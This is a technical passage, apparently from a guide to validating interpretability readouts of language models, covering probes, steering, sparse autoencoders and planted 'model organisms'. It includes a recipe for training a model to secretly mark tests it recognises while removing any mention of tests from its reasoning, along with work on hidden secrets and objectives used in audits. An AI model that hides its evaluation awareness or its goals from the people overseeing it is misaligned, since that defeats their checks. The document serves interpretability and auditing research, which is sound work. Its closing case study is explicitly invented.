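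Steering along a probe's own direction can fail, or work for the wrong reason, even if the probe is accurate. Schouten and Bloem distinguish two directions. Write $x_i^+$ and $x_i^-$ for the two normalised activations of a contrast pair. The separating direction $n$ puts them on opposite sides of zero, while the translation direction $t$ leads from one to the other:

$$\mathrm{sgn}(n \cdot x_i^+) = -\,\mathrm{sgn}(n \cdot x_i^-), \qquad x_i^+ = x_i^- + \alpha_i\,t$$

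CCS looks for $n$, but an intervention needs $t$. The two are the same only if the model represents the other features at right angles to the one of interest.

Suppose that an activation has only two numbers and contains two features, truth $s$ along $(1,0)$ and likelihood $u$ along $(1,1)/\sqrt2$:

$$h = s\,(1,0) + u\,\frac{(1,1)}{\sqrt2}$$

A probe for truth has to ignore likelihood, so its direction must be perpendicular to $(1,1)$. That gives $n = (1,-1)/\sqrt2$, and the probe works perfectly because $n \cdot h = s/\sqrt2$. But the direction that changes only truth is $t = (1,0)$. To see what steering along $n$ does, we can write $n$ in terms of the two features:

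$$\frac{(1,-1)}{\sqrt2} = \sqrt2\,(1,0) - \frac{(1,1)}{\sqrt2}$$

Each unit of steering along $n$ raises truth by $\sqrt2$ and lowers likelihood by 1. To turn a false sentence ($s=-1$) into a true one ($s=+1$), we steer by $\sqrt2$, which also lowers likelihood by $\sqrt2$. If the model's answer changes, either shift could be the cause. If it doesn't, the effects of the two shifts may have cancelled out. Steering by 2 along $t$ makes the same change to truth and doesn't change likelihood.

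Removal has a similar problem. Deleting the part of $h$ along $n$ brings truth to zero but changes likelihood from $u$ to $u + s/\sqrt2$, so the second feature now carries information about truth. Deleting the part along $t$ leaves likelihood unchanged but sets truth to $-u/\sqrt2$. A clean removal measures with one direction and edits with the other:

$$h \;\rightarrow\; h - \frac{n \cdot h}{n \cdot t}\,t$$

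In this example, it subtracts exactly $s\,(1,0)$.

A validator can estimate $t$ without labels from contrast pairs. In the ideal case, all the differences $x_i^+ - x_i^-$ lie along $t$, so $t$ is their leading principal component. Real pairs also differ in other ways, so this estimate needs the same controls as any other. If a readout classifies well but steering along its weights has no effect, it is sensible to repeat the test with $t$.

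### Edits that work for the wrong reason

Patching along a direction can change the output even if the model doesn't normally use that direction. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that such a patch can activate a dormant pathway, which is one that can affect the output but doesn't on ordinary inputs.

An example with two numbers shows the mechanism. Let the activation be $(a, b)$. The first number is $+1$ for true sentences and $-1$ for false ones, but later layers ignore it. Later layers do respond to $b$, but $b$ is 0 on every ordinary sentence. The model gets its answer from somewhere else entirely. Now take $v = (1,1)/\sqrt2$ and copy the part along $v$ from a true sentence, $(1,0)$, into a false one, $(-1,0)$:

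$$(-1,0) + \left(\frac{1}{\sqrt2} + \frac{1}{\sqrt2}\right)\frac{(1,1)}{\sqrt2} = (0,1)$$

The second number has gone from 0 to 1, so the output moves. Copying from a false sentence into a true one gives $(0,-1)$ and moves the output the other way. The patch therefore appears to switch the model's representation of truth. Removing $v$ would not reveal the mistake, because it turns $(-1,0)$ into $(-\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$, which activates the same pathway.

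Copying each number separately does expose it. Copying $a$ alone has no effect because later layers don't read it, and copying $b$ alone has no effect because it is 0 in both runs. To run this test in a real model, the validator first has to split the direction into a part that later layers read and a part that they don't.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues disputed the diagnosis in a 2024 reply. They argued that this notion of an illusion also covers explanations most people would consider good, and that the illusions found in practice resulted from how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their interventions. The first objection is persuasive, because almost any direction in a real network has some part that later layers ignore, so having such a part can't be enough to discredit a direction. Makelov and colleagues conclude that patching a subspace needs additional evidence to support it,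 but they don't reject the method.

An intervention can also succeed because the learned map between activations and concepts is too flexible. In 2025, Sutter and colleagues proved that if this map can be any non-linear function, then under fairly mild assumptions it can match any neural network to any algorithm. They also got perfect match scores on a language task using randomly initialised models that could not do the task. A successful match is therefore informative only if the map is restricted, for example to linear functions. The proof concerns maps fitted to make interventions succeed, so it doesn't directly apply to an NLA, whose reconstructor learns only to rebuild activations. But it is a good reason to repeat an intervention on an untrained copy of the target model whenever the procedure includes a powerful learned component.

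Even when intervening on a state changes the model's output, the label given to that state can be wrong. *Causal Sufficiency Without Semantic Alignment* tested three models on judging whether arithmetic was correct. It used distributed alignment search, which learns a subspace whose contents, when swapped between runs, change the output as swapping a proposed variable would. The resulting subspace could steer wrong judgements towards right ones, so it seemed to represent arithmetic truth. On new examples, however, a probe on this subspace predicted the true answer no better than chance but predicted the model's own answer perfectly.

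This result would be consistent with a claim about belief, since a readout of belief should share the model's mistakes. But a subspace that encodes only the model's upcoming answer would pass the same test as one that encodes its belief. Distinguishing the two requires cases where the model gives an answer it doesn't believe.

### Readable properties that do not drive behaviour

The experiment by Tiwari and colleagues, mentioned earlier, found little overlap between the SAE directions that a truth probe weights and those that affect the model's answer. This is weaker evidence against the probe than the paper's title suggests, because removing the probe's whole direction flipped 18.1 percent of the model's answers. The table shows the results of removing sets of 16 SAE directions instead.

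| How they chose the 16 directions | Answers flipped | Relative change in the probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution to the probe's score, including how active each one is | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| High on both lists (probe weight and effect on the answer) | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Closest to the probe's direction | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| At random | 0.8% | 0.002 |

Removing the first set had nearly as much effect as removing the whole direction, although the researchers chose that set without looking at the model's answers. The third set had much less effect, even though it removed 13.9 percent of the activation's length, compared with 5.7 percent for the second. So we can't infer which features the model uses from a probe's weights alone.

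The flips also give some evidence that the second set is linked to truth. When the model was instructed to deceive, removing the set changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 the other way. Accuracy fell from 40.3 to 33.0 percent of 800 statements, so about 74 of the 90 flips turned a right answer into a wrong one. At least 70 of the 86 changes to "False" must therefore have been on true statements, although well under half of the model's "True" answers were on true statements. A general bias towards "False" would explain the direction of the flips, but it would explain their concentration on true statements only if the instruction to deceive had already left the model closer to switching its answers on those statements.

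Other studies found clearer gaps between what a probe can read and what the model does. In *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), Qwen3.5-9B answered "yes" to nearly every question in one set of short logic problems, but the best linear probe separated the problems whose right answer was "yes" from the others with an AUC of 1.00, and with AUCs of 0.92 to 1.00 on equivalent versions. The information the probe read had almost no influence on what the model wrote, though someone looking only at the probe would conclude that the model knew the answers.

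The same paper shows why a specific effect may still not be the predicted one. When the researchers disabled four attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, in Qwen3-8B, the model gave matching answers to equivalent problems 93 percent of the time, up from 81 percent. But its accuracy fell from 64.5 to 59 percent on the original problems and from 59.5 to 52 percent on the equivalents, so someone who measured only consistency would have mistaken the change for an improvement.

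*On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) tested whether more accurate probes are more useful for steering. It inserted cues into prompts and checked whether a model's written reasoning acknowledged them. Across four cues on GPQA, the effect of steering showed no relationship with the probe's AUC for any model. A relationship would be hard to detect with only four cues and AUCs between 0.61 and 0.70, so the result doesn't rule one out among probes that differ more.

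Internal representations can also become readable before they become causal, as *Lagged Coupling* (2026) reports after comparing models at different stages of training. The paper counts a property as causal only if an edit along the reading direction changes the answer more than matched null edits do. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* studies small transformers trained on sequences of balanced brackets. It found that probes could read several properties of the nesting, such as its depth, but that these properties played different causal roles.

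### What a null result can mean

Suppose that the edit changes nothing. The first thing to work out is how large an effect the experiment could have missed. Jayabahu steered the model that lies to rivals about a secret bit, using the direction from the probe that read the bit perfectly. At small doses, none of the 1,000 rival trials at each strength produced a truthful answer. If an event never occurs in $n$ trials, the 95 percent upper limit on its rate is

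$$1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

which is 0.3 percent for 1,000 trials but 26 percent for ten. Jayabahu's result therefore excludes all but a tiny effect at those doses. But the doses were at most 8.6 percent of the typical activation length, far below the strength that changed the rhyme in Opus 4.6. The model also never told rivals the truth before steering, so the experiment could have detected an increase in truthful answers but not a decrease.

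The model may also store the same state in several places. Suppose later layers add two copies of it, $s_A + s_B$, each equal to $+1$, and the model answers "yes" if the sum is positive. Removing either copy leaves a sum of 1 and the answer unchanged, so a validator who tested them one at a time would wrongly conclude that neither matters. Removing both leaves 0, and the model no longer answers "yes". Steering a single copy can change the answer even when removing it doesn't, because pushing $s_A$ to $-3$ makes the sum negative with $s_B$ intact. Jayabahu's prompt explicitly included the secret bit, so the model could have recovered it from the prompt after the edit.

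The edit may have been made at the wrong layer. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) studied a direction related to vision and language in the model Chameleon-7B. A probe using the full activation was close to perfect at every layer, so its accuracy didn't show where to intervene. Even a probe restricted to the single direction worked well from the first layer to the sixteenth, but editing had the largest effect on the model's behaviour at one early layer, where the restricted probe was perfect. In a second model, BAGEL, probe accuracy varied by layer, but editing along one direction had no effect.

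If adding and removing the state have both passed their controls, we can read the results together.

| Adding the state | Removing the state | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|
| Changes the output as predicted | Changes the output as predicted | The model uses the state on these prompts |
| Changes the output as predicted | No effect | The state can drive the output, but the model has another copy or route |
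| No effect | Changes the output as predicted | The model needs the state, but more of it makes no difference |
| No effect | No effect | Use is not established at this layer and strength |

Before accepting the last row, a validator can remove the direction at several layers and tokens at once to account for some kinds of redundancy. A broader edit does more damage, so the validator also needs to remove the random and competing directions in the same way. The validator can also include an edit that should certainly work, such as steering towards a different topic at the same layer and strength. If that edit has no effect either, the experiment has failed, and its null result is not evidence about the readout.

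## Testing on models whose hidden state was planted

Researchers can also obtain the missing labels by creating the hidden state themselves. They build activations out of known features, or train a model to withhold information they chose, and then check whether a readout finds it. A model trained for this purpose is called a model organism. Building one and confirming that it works as intended takes a lot of effort, but researchers can then count how often a readout is right.

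The table orders the options from least to most realistic.

| Test system | What its builders know exactly | What they give up |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic activations | Every feature, its direction and when it is active | Text, behaviour and a model that computes anything |
| Transformers built to run a known algorithm | The algorithm and where the model stores each variable | Language and general knowledge |
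| Language models with a fixed secret | The secret, which is the same in every conversation | Where the model stores the secret and when it is active |
| Language models whose hidden state varies by prompt | How the model marked each response | Certainty that the mark matches the state |

### Synthetic activations with known features

SAEs should recover the features that a model combines in its activations. To test this directly, Korznikov and colleagues made activations of 100 numbers each by adding up a few of 3,200 random directions:

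$$x = \sum_{i=1}^{3200} b_i\, c_i\, f_i$$

Here $f_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, $b_i$ is 1 if the feature is active and 0 if it isn't, and $c_i$ is its strength. About 20 features were active at a time. The researchers gave four kinds of SAE the right dictionary size and the right number of active features, then looked for the learned direction closest to each true one.

When all features were equally common, a design called TopK, which keeps a fixed number of directions active for each activation, recovered 99.9 percent of them. The other three designs explained about two thirds of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. With a match defined as a cosine similarity above 0.8, one of them found only 3 of the 3,200 features. In a more realistic version, some features were far more common than others. All four designs then explained about 71 percent of the variance, but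 TopK recovered 43 percent of the features and the others only 7 to 9 percent.

The SAEs recovered almost only the most common features, which helps explain the good reconstruction. The researchers drew the feature frequencies log-uniformly from $10^{-5.5}$ to $10^{-1.2}$, so the most common fraction $q$ of the features accounts for about $1 - 10^{-4.3q}$ of all feature activity. For $q = 0.08$, this is 55 percent, so an SAE can reconstruct a lot from very few true features. Frequency can't explain the result with equally common features. In that case, the SAEs must have rebuilt the activations from other directions, which is easy when 3,200 directions share only 100 dimensions.

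These features were independent of one another, unlike those of a real model. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) used 16,384 features in 768 dimensions and made many of them depend on each other. For example, "golden retriever" can be active only when "dog" is, and "dog" and "bird" can't be active together. The benchmark scored each learned direction as a detector of its closest feature, using F1, which is high only if the detector catches most occurrences and raises few false alarms. The best SAEs reached about 0.88, while linear probes trained with labels averaged 0.974, so the activations contained information that the SAEs missed.

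Reconstruction was again a poor guide to feature recovery. SAEs that select their active directions one at a time, each to explain what the previous ones left over, explained the most variance but recovered features poorly. When the researchers packed the features into fewer dimensions, increasing their overlap, these SAEs explained more variance but recovered the features less well.

Even with complete ground truth, researchers can get different answers about which SAE is best. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso got the best recovery from Matryoshka SAEs, which are also trained to reconstruct each activation from only the first part of their dictionary. Korznikov and colleagues tested four designs on the same benchmark, and TopK came first and Matryoshka last. The two teams used different measures of recovery and different training settings, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso did not include TopK.

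Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that an SAE that fails on data built to fit its assumptions is unlikely to work on a real model. They also note that several patterns known from SAEs on language models reappear in their synthetic data. But TopK's advantage did not carry over to real activations, where versions with random parts remained competitive with the fully trained one. Synthetic data therefore seem more useful for exposing a method's weaknesses than for choosing between methods.

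Researchers can also use known features to check whether validation scores are reliable. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) examined the standard scores for SAEs, including one called spurious correlation removal. To compute this score, researchers train a deliberately biased probe, for instance on data in which every doctor is male, then remove the SAE directions linked to the unwanted attribute and measure how much of the bias disappears. On synthetic SAEs of known quality, the score was negatively correlated with quality when the procedure removed many directions. On a real model, the score fell as training progressed, which would imply that an untrained SAE is better. Chanin recommends against using it. The scores for automatic descriptions could not be checked in this way, because synthetic features have no text to describe.

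### Transformers built to run a known algorithm

Tracr (Lindner et al., 2023) compiles a short program into the weights of a transformer. If the program computes the fraction of tokens so far that are the letter "x", we know where the transformer stores that number and can check exactly whether a probe reads it. However, Tracr stores variables separately, whereas trained models pack many features into overlapping directions. *InterpBench* (Gupta et al., 2024) narrows this gap by training small transformers so that swapping a chosen component's activation between two inputs changes the output in the same way as swapping the matching variable in a known algorithm.

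The builders of these models know which variables affect the output, so the models are useful for checking intervention methods. They can't be used to test a verbalizer made from the target model, because a copy of a model that only counts letters can't describe anything. These models also have nothing like a belief or a suspicion.

### Language models with a fixed secret

In an early attempt with language models, *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023), Mallen and colleagues fine-tuned models to answer correctly when a prompt mentioned Alice and to make systematic errors when it mentioned Bob. Probes trained on Alice's prompts usually still tracked the correct answer on Bob's. The best method recovered 89 percent of the gap in AUC between the two contexts, but it was trained on labelled answers. The result shows that the correct answers remained readable, but it doesn't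 show that a label-free method would find them.

Secret-word models provide a cleaner test of whether a readout uses more than the text. Torrielli and colleagues used twenty copies of each target model, each copy with a different secret word, and gave them all the same 100 prompts, such as "Hint me". A predictor that sees only the text must give the same answer for all twenty copies, so it can be right at most 5 percent of the time. The oracles were right on 17 to 65 percent of samples, so they must have used information from the activations.

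Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, found that training an oracle on the model it will audit can give worse results. They fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B to play a word game in which the model hides one of five words (leaf, moon, wave, flag or book), then trained oracles on the activations of the original model and of each copy. The table gives the results for copies that were trained only on the word game and were willing to give hints.

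| The oracle's training activations came from | Named the exact word | Named the word or something close in meaning |
|---|---|---|
| The original model | 94% | 99% |
| A copy with a different secret word | 71% | 86% |
| A copy with the same secret word | 35% | 51% |

An oracle trained on the "leaf" model tended to miss "leaf" but could still report other words, so the oracles had not become worse at reading in general. When a model was hiding both "leaf" and "moon", that oracle reported "moon" much more readily. Linear probes could still identify the secret word from the oracle's own late activations, so the information had reached the oracle but did not appear in its answer. Undoing the oracle's fine-tuning in layers 18 to 23 restored the missing word best. With models trained to refuse all questions about their secret, every oracle did worse and the differences were smaller.

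The oracle probably learned to ignore the word because the word left a trace in every training activation but was never the answer to a training question. An NLA could fail in the same way. Its reconstructor can learn whatever is constant across activations without help from the text, just as a sentence about Carthage that appeared in every explanation didn't help it. A validator who suspects that a model always has some hidden goal should also try a reader trained on an earlier or ordinary version of that model.

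Another weakness of fixed secrets is that a probe can identify the secret by recognising the model. Bersia and Gaintseva identified the secret word almost perfectly with linear probes on the target models' activations. But examples from the same models appeared in both the training and the test data, so the probes may have recognised the models rather than the words. An oracle trained only on the original model could not have learned to recognise the target models, so its success is better evidence.

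Sheshadri and colleagues (2026) planted behaviours that are closer to what an auditor would look for. They built 56 models for *AuditBench*, each with a behaviour that direct questioning does not reveal. Models trained on synthetic documents were easier to audit than models trained on examples of the behaviour, so a tool's success rate depends partly on how researchers plant the behaviour. Some tools that worked well in isolation did not help an auditing agent.

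Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave auditing agents an NLA for a model with a planted hidden objective. Because the researchers knew the objective, they could grade the agents' conclusions. The NLA helped the agents find the objective, but SAEs did not. Like the discovery of the faulty training data behind the Russian replies, this result supports using NLAs to find leads but provides little evidence about whether any one explanation is accurate.

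### A model that marks the tests it recognises

A model's suspicion that it is being tested changes from one prompt to the next, so a secret that never changes is a poor substitute for it. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, trained the open model Qwen3.5-27B to provide a label for each prompt. Whenever it recognises an evaluation, it should put the section sign (§) somewhere in its answer, without mentioning the evaluation in its reasoning. The training had three stages:

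1. GPT-4.1 wrote 164,470 documents about a fictional company, Guild AI, whose X100 models add the sign when they judge that they are being evaluated. Qwen learned this rule from the documents, and a system prompt then told it that it was an X100 model.
2. Qwen now used the sign but also reasoned at length about tests and about whether to use it. The researchers collected responses to benchmark questions that had the sign and responses to real user messages that did not. DeepSeek V4 Pro removed the discussion of tests and of the sign, and Qwen trained on 5,000 of the edited responses.
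3. Qwen then trained on 31,644 pairs of responses to prefer the edited version to the original. In half of the pairs, the researchers had also removed the sign from the rejected version where it belonged, or added it where it didn't.

They checked the result by telling the model whether it was being evaluated. The table shows the percentage of responses with the sign.

| Prompts | No statement | Told that it is being evaluated | Told that it is not |
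|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (multiple-choice knowledge questions) | 99.7 | 99.9 | 0.1 |
| BBH (reasoning problems) | 63.2 | 83.3 | 0.9 |
| HarmBench (harmful requests) | 5.0 | 94.3 | 0.0 |
| EvalAwareBench (harmful requests with added cues) | 11.7 | 70.8 | 0.3 |
| Triggers (requests with hints of a test) | 4.8 | 87.9 | 0.0 |
| AgentHarm (harmful tasks using tools) | 0.0 | 6.3 | 0.0 |
| WildChat (real user messages) | 14.8 | 62.1 | 0.2 |

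Both statements contain a form of the word "evaluate" but have opposite effects, so the model is not just reacting to that word. Telling it that an enterprise customer was using it had much less effect, lowering the rate on MMLU only to 98.3 percent, which is reasonable because a customer can test a model too.

The researchers also compared the signs with what the original Qwen had written about the same prompts. The trained model used the sign 72.4 percent of the time when the original had written that a question looked like a test, and 16.5 percent of the time otherwise. It used the sign only 10.6 percent of the time when the original had written that the user might be testing it, compared with 23.7 percent otherwise. The sign therefore mainly shows that the model recognized a test-like question, and it misses suspicion about the user's motives.

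The training also removed most remarks in the reasoning that a question looked like a test. A judge model read the reasoning in 714 cases where the sign appeared, and 621 of them contained no such remark.

### Reading the marker in advance

Donnelly and colleagues fitted or built every readout on the original Qwen, so none could have learned what the sign meant. They applied the readouts to the trained model at eleven positions before the sign appeared and measured how well the scores predicted it.

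Four of the ten probes came from pairs of prompts such as "You are talking to an AI evaluator" and "You are talking to a real user". The other six were trained on passages where the original model wrote that it recognised a test. Each of the 22 Jacobian Lens readouts summed the probabilities the lens gives to words such as "evaluation" or "deployment", and some subtracted one group's total from another's. The activation oracle was asked whether the model believed it was in evaluation or deployment.

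All three kinds of readout worked best at the last token before the model began its reasoning. The table gives their AUCs at that token for the four datasets with enough responses of both kinds.

| Prompts | Probe from 16 prompt pairs | Best probe | Best lens readout | Best oracle readout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat | 0.477 | 0.794 | 0.821 | 0.562 |
| BBH | 0.931 | 0.850 | 0.777 | 0.716 |
| EvalAwareBench | 0.494 | 0.512 | 0.657 | 0.702 |
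| Triggers | 0.443 | 0.527 | 0.516 | 0.517 |
| Median | 0.485 | 0.661 | 0.717 | 0.632 |

On Triggers, no readout was clearly better than guessing. The BBH scores are better but are little evidence of recognition, because every BBH prompt begins with "Answer" or "Make" and that word alone predicts the sign with an AUC of 0.973. The best scores that might reflect recognition are on WildChat, but a text-only predictor would be needed to rule out message format as the explanation.

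The medians also overstate how well the readouts work, because the researchers used the same labels to pick the best readout of each kind and to score it. As a control, they tested 12 neutral directions unrelated to evaluation, choosing the layers in the same way. The 95th percentile of these directions was 0.692 at the same position, higher than the best probe's 0.661. A version of the lens based on Anthropic's published word list had a median of only 0.531. With the oracle's training switched off, the best of the same 18 oracle readouts reached 0.580, so the training added little. Halfway through the model's reasoning, no probe had a median above 0.542.

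Noise in the labels could lower these scores too. Donnelly and colleagues used a single response to each prompt as its label, because the overall rate of signs stayed similar when they repeated the prompts eight times. But a stable rate doesn't mean that the same prompts get the sign each time. On 200 EvalAwareBench prompts, the rate averaged 11.9 percent, with a standard deviation of 1.9 points. If the same prompts got the sign every time, the standard deviation would be zero. A spread of this size would arise if, for example, 30 percent of the prompts got the sign 40 percent of the time and the rest never did:

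$$\sqrt{\frac{0.3 \times 0.4 \times 0.6}{200}} \approx 0.019$$

A readout that perfectly separated these two groups of prompts would have an AUC of about 0.90 when scored against single responses. This estimate is rough because it is based on only eight repeats, but noise of this kind would not explain scores between 0.49 and 0.70.

The probe from 16 prompt pairs also shows that steering along a direction can change a behavior that the direction doesn't predict. On EvalAwareBench, the probe predicted the sign no better than chance. But steering along the same direction raised how often the sign appeared from 11.7 to 56.4 percent, and steering the opposite way lowered it to 0.2 percent. Adding the direction may work much like telling the model that it is being evaluated, which has a similar effect. Someone who tested only the steering would have concluded that the direction was a good readout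 of recognition.

### Why fixed secrets are easier to read

An oracle trained on the original model named the secret word in 94 percent of cases, while another could barely tell whether a model recognised a test. The secret word was easier to detect, probably because a model trained only to hide it carries a trace of it through most of its activations. Recognition of a test differs only between prompts, which also differ in topic, length and format, and any of these may change the activations more than recognition does.

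A fixed secret also lets an auditor combine evidence from many prompts. Suppose an oracle outputs the right word 20 percent of the time and any given wrong word at most 5 percent of the time. Over 100 prompts, the right word should appear about 20 times and any other word at most about 5 times, so the most common answer is almost certainly correct. This doesn't work for a state that changes with each prompt.

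A weak readout of a changing state can still compare groups. If scores in both classes are normally distributed with the same spread, an AUC of 0.66 means the class averages are about 0.58 standard deviations apart. With 100 prompts from each class, this difference is about four times its standard error. The readout could then often be wrong about individual prompts and still show that one set raises more suspicion than another, provided the sets don't differ in a competing feature. The group comparisons for Claude Opus 4.6 could therefore be right even if a similar readout can't be trusted on one conversation.

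Two simpler explanations are less convincing. One is that readouts fitted on the original model don't work after fine-tuning. But the oracle that found the secret words was also trained on an original model, although its targets had been trained less than Donnelly and colleagues' model. The other is that the model had not yet recognised the test at the position where the readouts did best. If so, the readouts' scores should have risen during the reasoning, but they mostly fell.

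### Whether planted states resemble natural ones

The main objection to all these tests is that fine-tuning may store a state differently from ordinary training. Results from the word games of Bersia and Gaintseva support this objection. Probes could identify the models' secrets even from responses to unrelated requests, whereas a fact learned in ordinary training is unlikely to be detectable in unrelated responses. Readouts that find planted secrets may do much worse on natural knowledge.

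Donnelly and colleagues avoid part of this problem. They planted a way of reporting recognition and relied on the model's existing ability to recognise tests, as the link with the original model's remarks suggests. But they also trained the model not to talk about tests, which may have changed the state they wanted to read and could weaken the signal that the Jacobian Lens depends on. The researchers could check this by running the lens on the model from before that training, when it still reasoned openly about tests. If the lens works there and fails afterwards, the suppression is responsible. This test would not show whether a model that had naturally stopped mentioning its suspicions would look more like the earlier version or the later one.

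The opposite worry is that the sign may not match whether the model recognises an evaluation. The later training stages rewarded the sign on benchmark questions and its absence on ordinary messages, so the model could have learned to recognise the format of those benchmarks. The near-perfect rates of the sign on multiple-choice questions fit this explanation. Format can't be the whole explanation, because telling the model that it is not being evaluated changes how often it uses the sign, although the model could be obeying the statement without believing it. The sign is also unreliable on tasks that use tools. When told that it was being evaluated, the model used the sign on only 6.3 percent of AgentHarm tasks, though it probably understood the statement on at least some of the others.

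If the label is wrong, a perfect readout of recognition would score badly, so we can't tell from the AUCs whether the readouts or the labels are at fault. A useful control would mix responses from the two conditions in which the model is told what is happening. A readout that couldn't separate those would almost certainly be at fault, but passing would prove little, because the prompt gives the answer.

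Donnelly and colleagues consider their test easy because the model relies on conspicuous cues. If so, we should not expect a readout that fails it to detect subtler recognition in a production model. That is a reasonable default, but it depends on the sign being a good label, and the experiment used only one model and one training method.

### Planting a state to test a readout

A validator who wants to run such a test can follow these steps:

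1. Choose a state like the one that the readout is for. If the real state changes between prompts, the planted one should too.
2. Fit the readout without access to the planted model, and fix its layer, token position and wording before looking at any of the new labels. Also try a reader trained on the planted model, to see whether it has learned to ignore the state.
3. Plant the state, and keep a copy of the model that has gone through similar training without it. Claims that the readout also makes about this copy are false alarms.
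4. Confirm the state by behaviour, on kinds of prompt that the training did not include. Push the state in both directions, for example by telling the model that it is or isn't being tested, and check that the behaviour follows.
5. Sample each prompt many times. Use the share of responses that show the behaviour as the label, or keep only prompts where nearly all responses agree.
6. Compare the readout with a predictor that sees only the text and with unrelated directions chosen in the same way. Look for accidental cues such as the first word of the prompt.
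7. Repeat the test with other base models and other training methods, such as synthetic documents and direct examples, and with and without training the model to hide the state. Report each result separately.

The last step takes the most resources, but one success is very weak evidence that the readout will work on the next model. Using the same formula as for steering trials that never succeed, the 95 percent upper confidence limit on a readout's failure rate for models of the same kind is 95 percent after one success and still 45 percent after five successes in a row.

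## A complete validation, worked through with numbers

The following case is invented, and so are its results. Published studies that bear on it appear by name.

A software company uses a model that edits code, runs commands and reads what its tools print. Sometimes a tool's output is wrong. For example, a test runner may report that all tests passed when it tested an old copy of the program. The company collects 1,000 cases in which a tool's output was wrong and the model continued without comment. It wants to know how often the model missed the error and how often it registered the error but wrote nothing about it.

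A team there has a label-free probe that might answer this. They used CCS to fit it to contrast pairs, which show the same command with opposite outputs, such as "all tests passed" and "some tests failed". The probe reads the last token of an output, and the team flags the output if its score for "wrong" is above 0.8. The team used labels for two choices. They set the probe's sign with twenty obvious errors, and they balanced the training commands so that "passed" was the right output as often as "failed", because Canavan and colleagues had found problems with unbalanced data.

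### The claim, its rivals and the stopping rules

Before testing, the team writes down the claim that a score above 0.8 means the model believes the output is wrong and uses this belief in choosing its next step. They also list what else could produce a high score. The output might be bad news or unexpected, or someone in the session might have called the tool unreliable. The probe might also pick up only what any reader could infer from the text.

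The table gives the order of the checks and the results that would interrupt it.

| Check | Time | Stop or go back if |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out pairs and several random seeds | An hour | The runs disagree with one another |
| Competing features | A day | The flag follows something that should not matter |
| Baselines | A day | A text-only predictor does as well, and the company only needs what the text shows |
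| Consistency | A day | Rewording changes the flag, or negation does not reverse it |
| Changed situations | A week | The model notices the change but the score does not move |
| Interventions | A week | The effect is no larger than a matched control's, and the decision depends on use |
| Planted states | A month | The probe flags planted cases hardly more often than controls |

Whenever the team repairs a probe, it treats the result as a new readout and returns to the first check. The team stops at any point where the surviving claim is too weak for the company's purpose, because a check that takes more work could not change the decision.

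### The cheaper checks

Ten runs from different seeds agree on 94 percent of held-out outputs. Their held-out loss is 0.06, compared with 0.20 for the best constant probe. The team continues, knowing only that the probe follows some property that varies consistently within the pairs.

Next, the team runs 400 outputs twice, once with a reviewer's comment that the tool is reliable and once with a comment that it is unreliable. The flag changes on 31 percent of the outputs, but swapping two neutral comments changes it on only 2 percent. The probe's output partly depends on the reviewer's opinion, so the team rejects the probe. They add comments at random to the training pairs, normalise the activations separately for each kind of comment and fit a new probe. The new probe also passes the first check, and the reviewer's comment changes its flag on only 3 percent of outputs. It flags wrong "passed"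 outputs about as often as wrong "failed" ones (57 and 55 percent), so it is not just detecting reports of failure.

The baseline is a model from another family that is given only the text of the session. It separates wrong outputs from right ones with an AUC of 0.85, and the probe reaches 0.84. If the company only wanted to find wrong outputs, the team would use the baseline. But the company wants to know what its own model registered, and the similar scores provide no evidence about that. The team therefore decides that the planted test must use outputs that nobody could judge from the text.

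The readout passes the consistency check. Rewording an output leaves the flag unchanged 91 percent of the time, and negating the output reverses the flag 87 percent of the time.

The team changes the situation by placing the same output after two versions of a program that differ by one character. The output is right for one version and wrong for the other. Separate copies of the model, when asked, identify the wrong outputs 92 percent of the time. The probe flags 58 percent of the wrong outputs and 5 percent of the right ones. It flags only 6 percent of outputs that are right but unlikely, such as a success from a check that passes one time in a hundred, so surprise alone doesn't explain the score.

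### The intervention narrows the claim

If the model uses what the probe reads, removing the probe's direction should make it less likely to run a suspect command again. The team tries this on 200 flagged outputs. Without an edit, the model repeats the command 40 percent of the time. Removing the direction lowers this to 36 percent, but removing a control direction, fitted the same way to mismatched pairs, lowers it to 37 percent. Steering towards a different topic at the same layer does change what the model writes, so the editing procedure works.

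The result differs from the control by one percentage point. If we treat the two results as separate samples, the true difference could still be up to about ten points. The team therefore hasn't established that the model uses what the readout measures, and must either test more layers or give up part of the claim.

The team gives up part of the claim because the company asked how often the model registers an error, and the model could register one without acting on it. It also drops the word "believes", because one of Herrmann and Levinstein's conditions for belief is that the model uses the representation. The claim is now "A score above 0.8 indicates that the model's activations mark the output as wrong."

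The company can no longer report that the model knew about an error and chose to carry on. If it needed to make that claim, the team would have to stop here or find better evidence of use, because the planted test only measures detection.

### From planted cases to a corrected rate

The team trains ten copies of the model on documents about an invented software library. Each copy learns different facts about which settings the library accepts. The line "setting accepted" therefore contradicts what one copy learned and agrees with what another learned, so a predictor that sees only the text can only guess. The team keeps only facts that a copy states correctly in at least 95 percent of separate samples.

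The probe flags 60 of 100 outputs that contradict a planted fact, a hit rate $h$ of 60 percent, and 8 of 200 that agree with one, a false-alarm rate $f$ of 4 percent. At least for planted facts, the probe can help distinguish the two kinds of output, which the text reader could not do.

On the company's 1,000 wrong outputs, the probe flags 260. This raw rate of 26 percent leaves out the cases that the probe missed and includes its false alarms. If the model registered the error in a share $\pi$ of cases, the flagged rate $r$ should be

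$$r = \pi h + (1 - \pi) f, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \pi = \frac{r - f}{h - f} = \frac{0.26 - 0.04}{0.60 - 0.04} \approx 0.39$$

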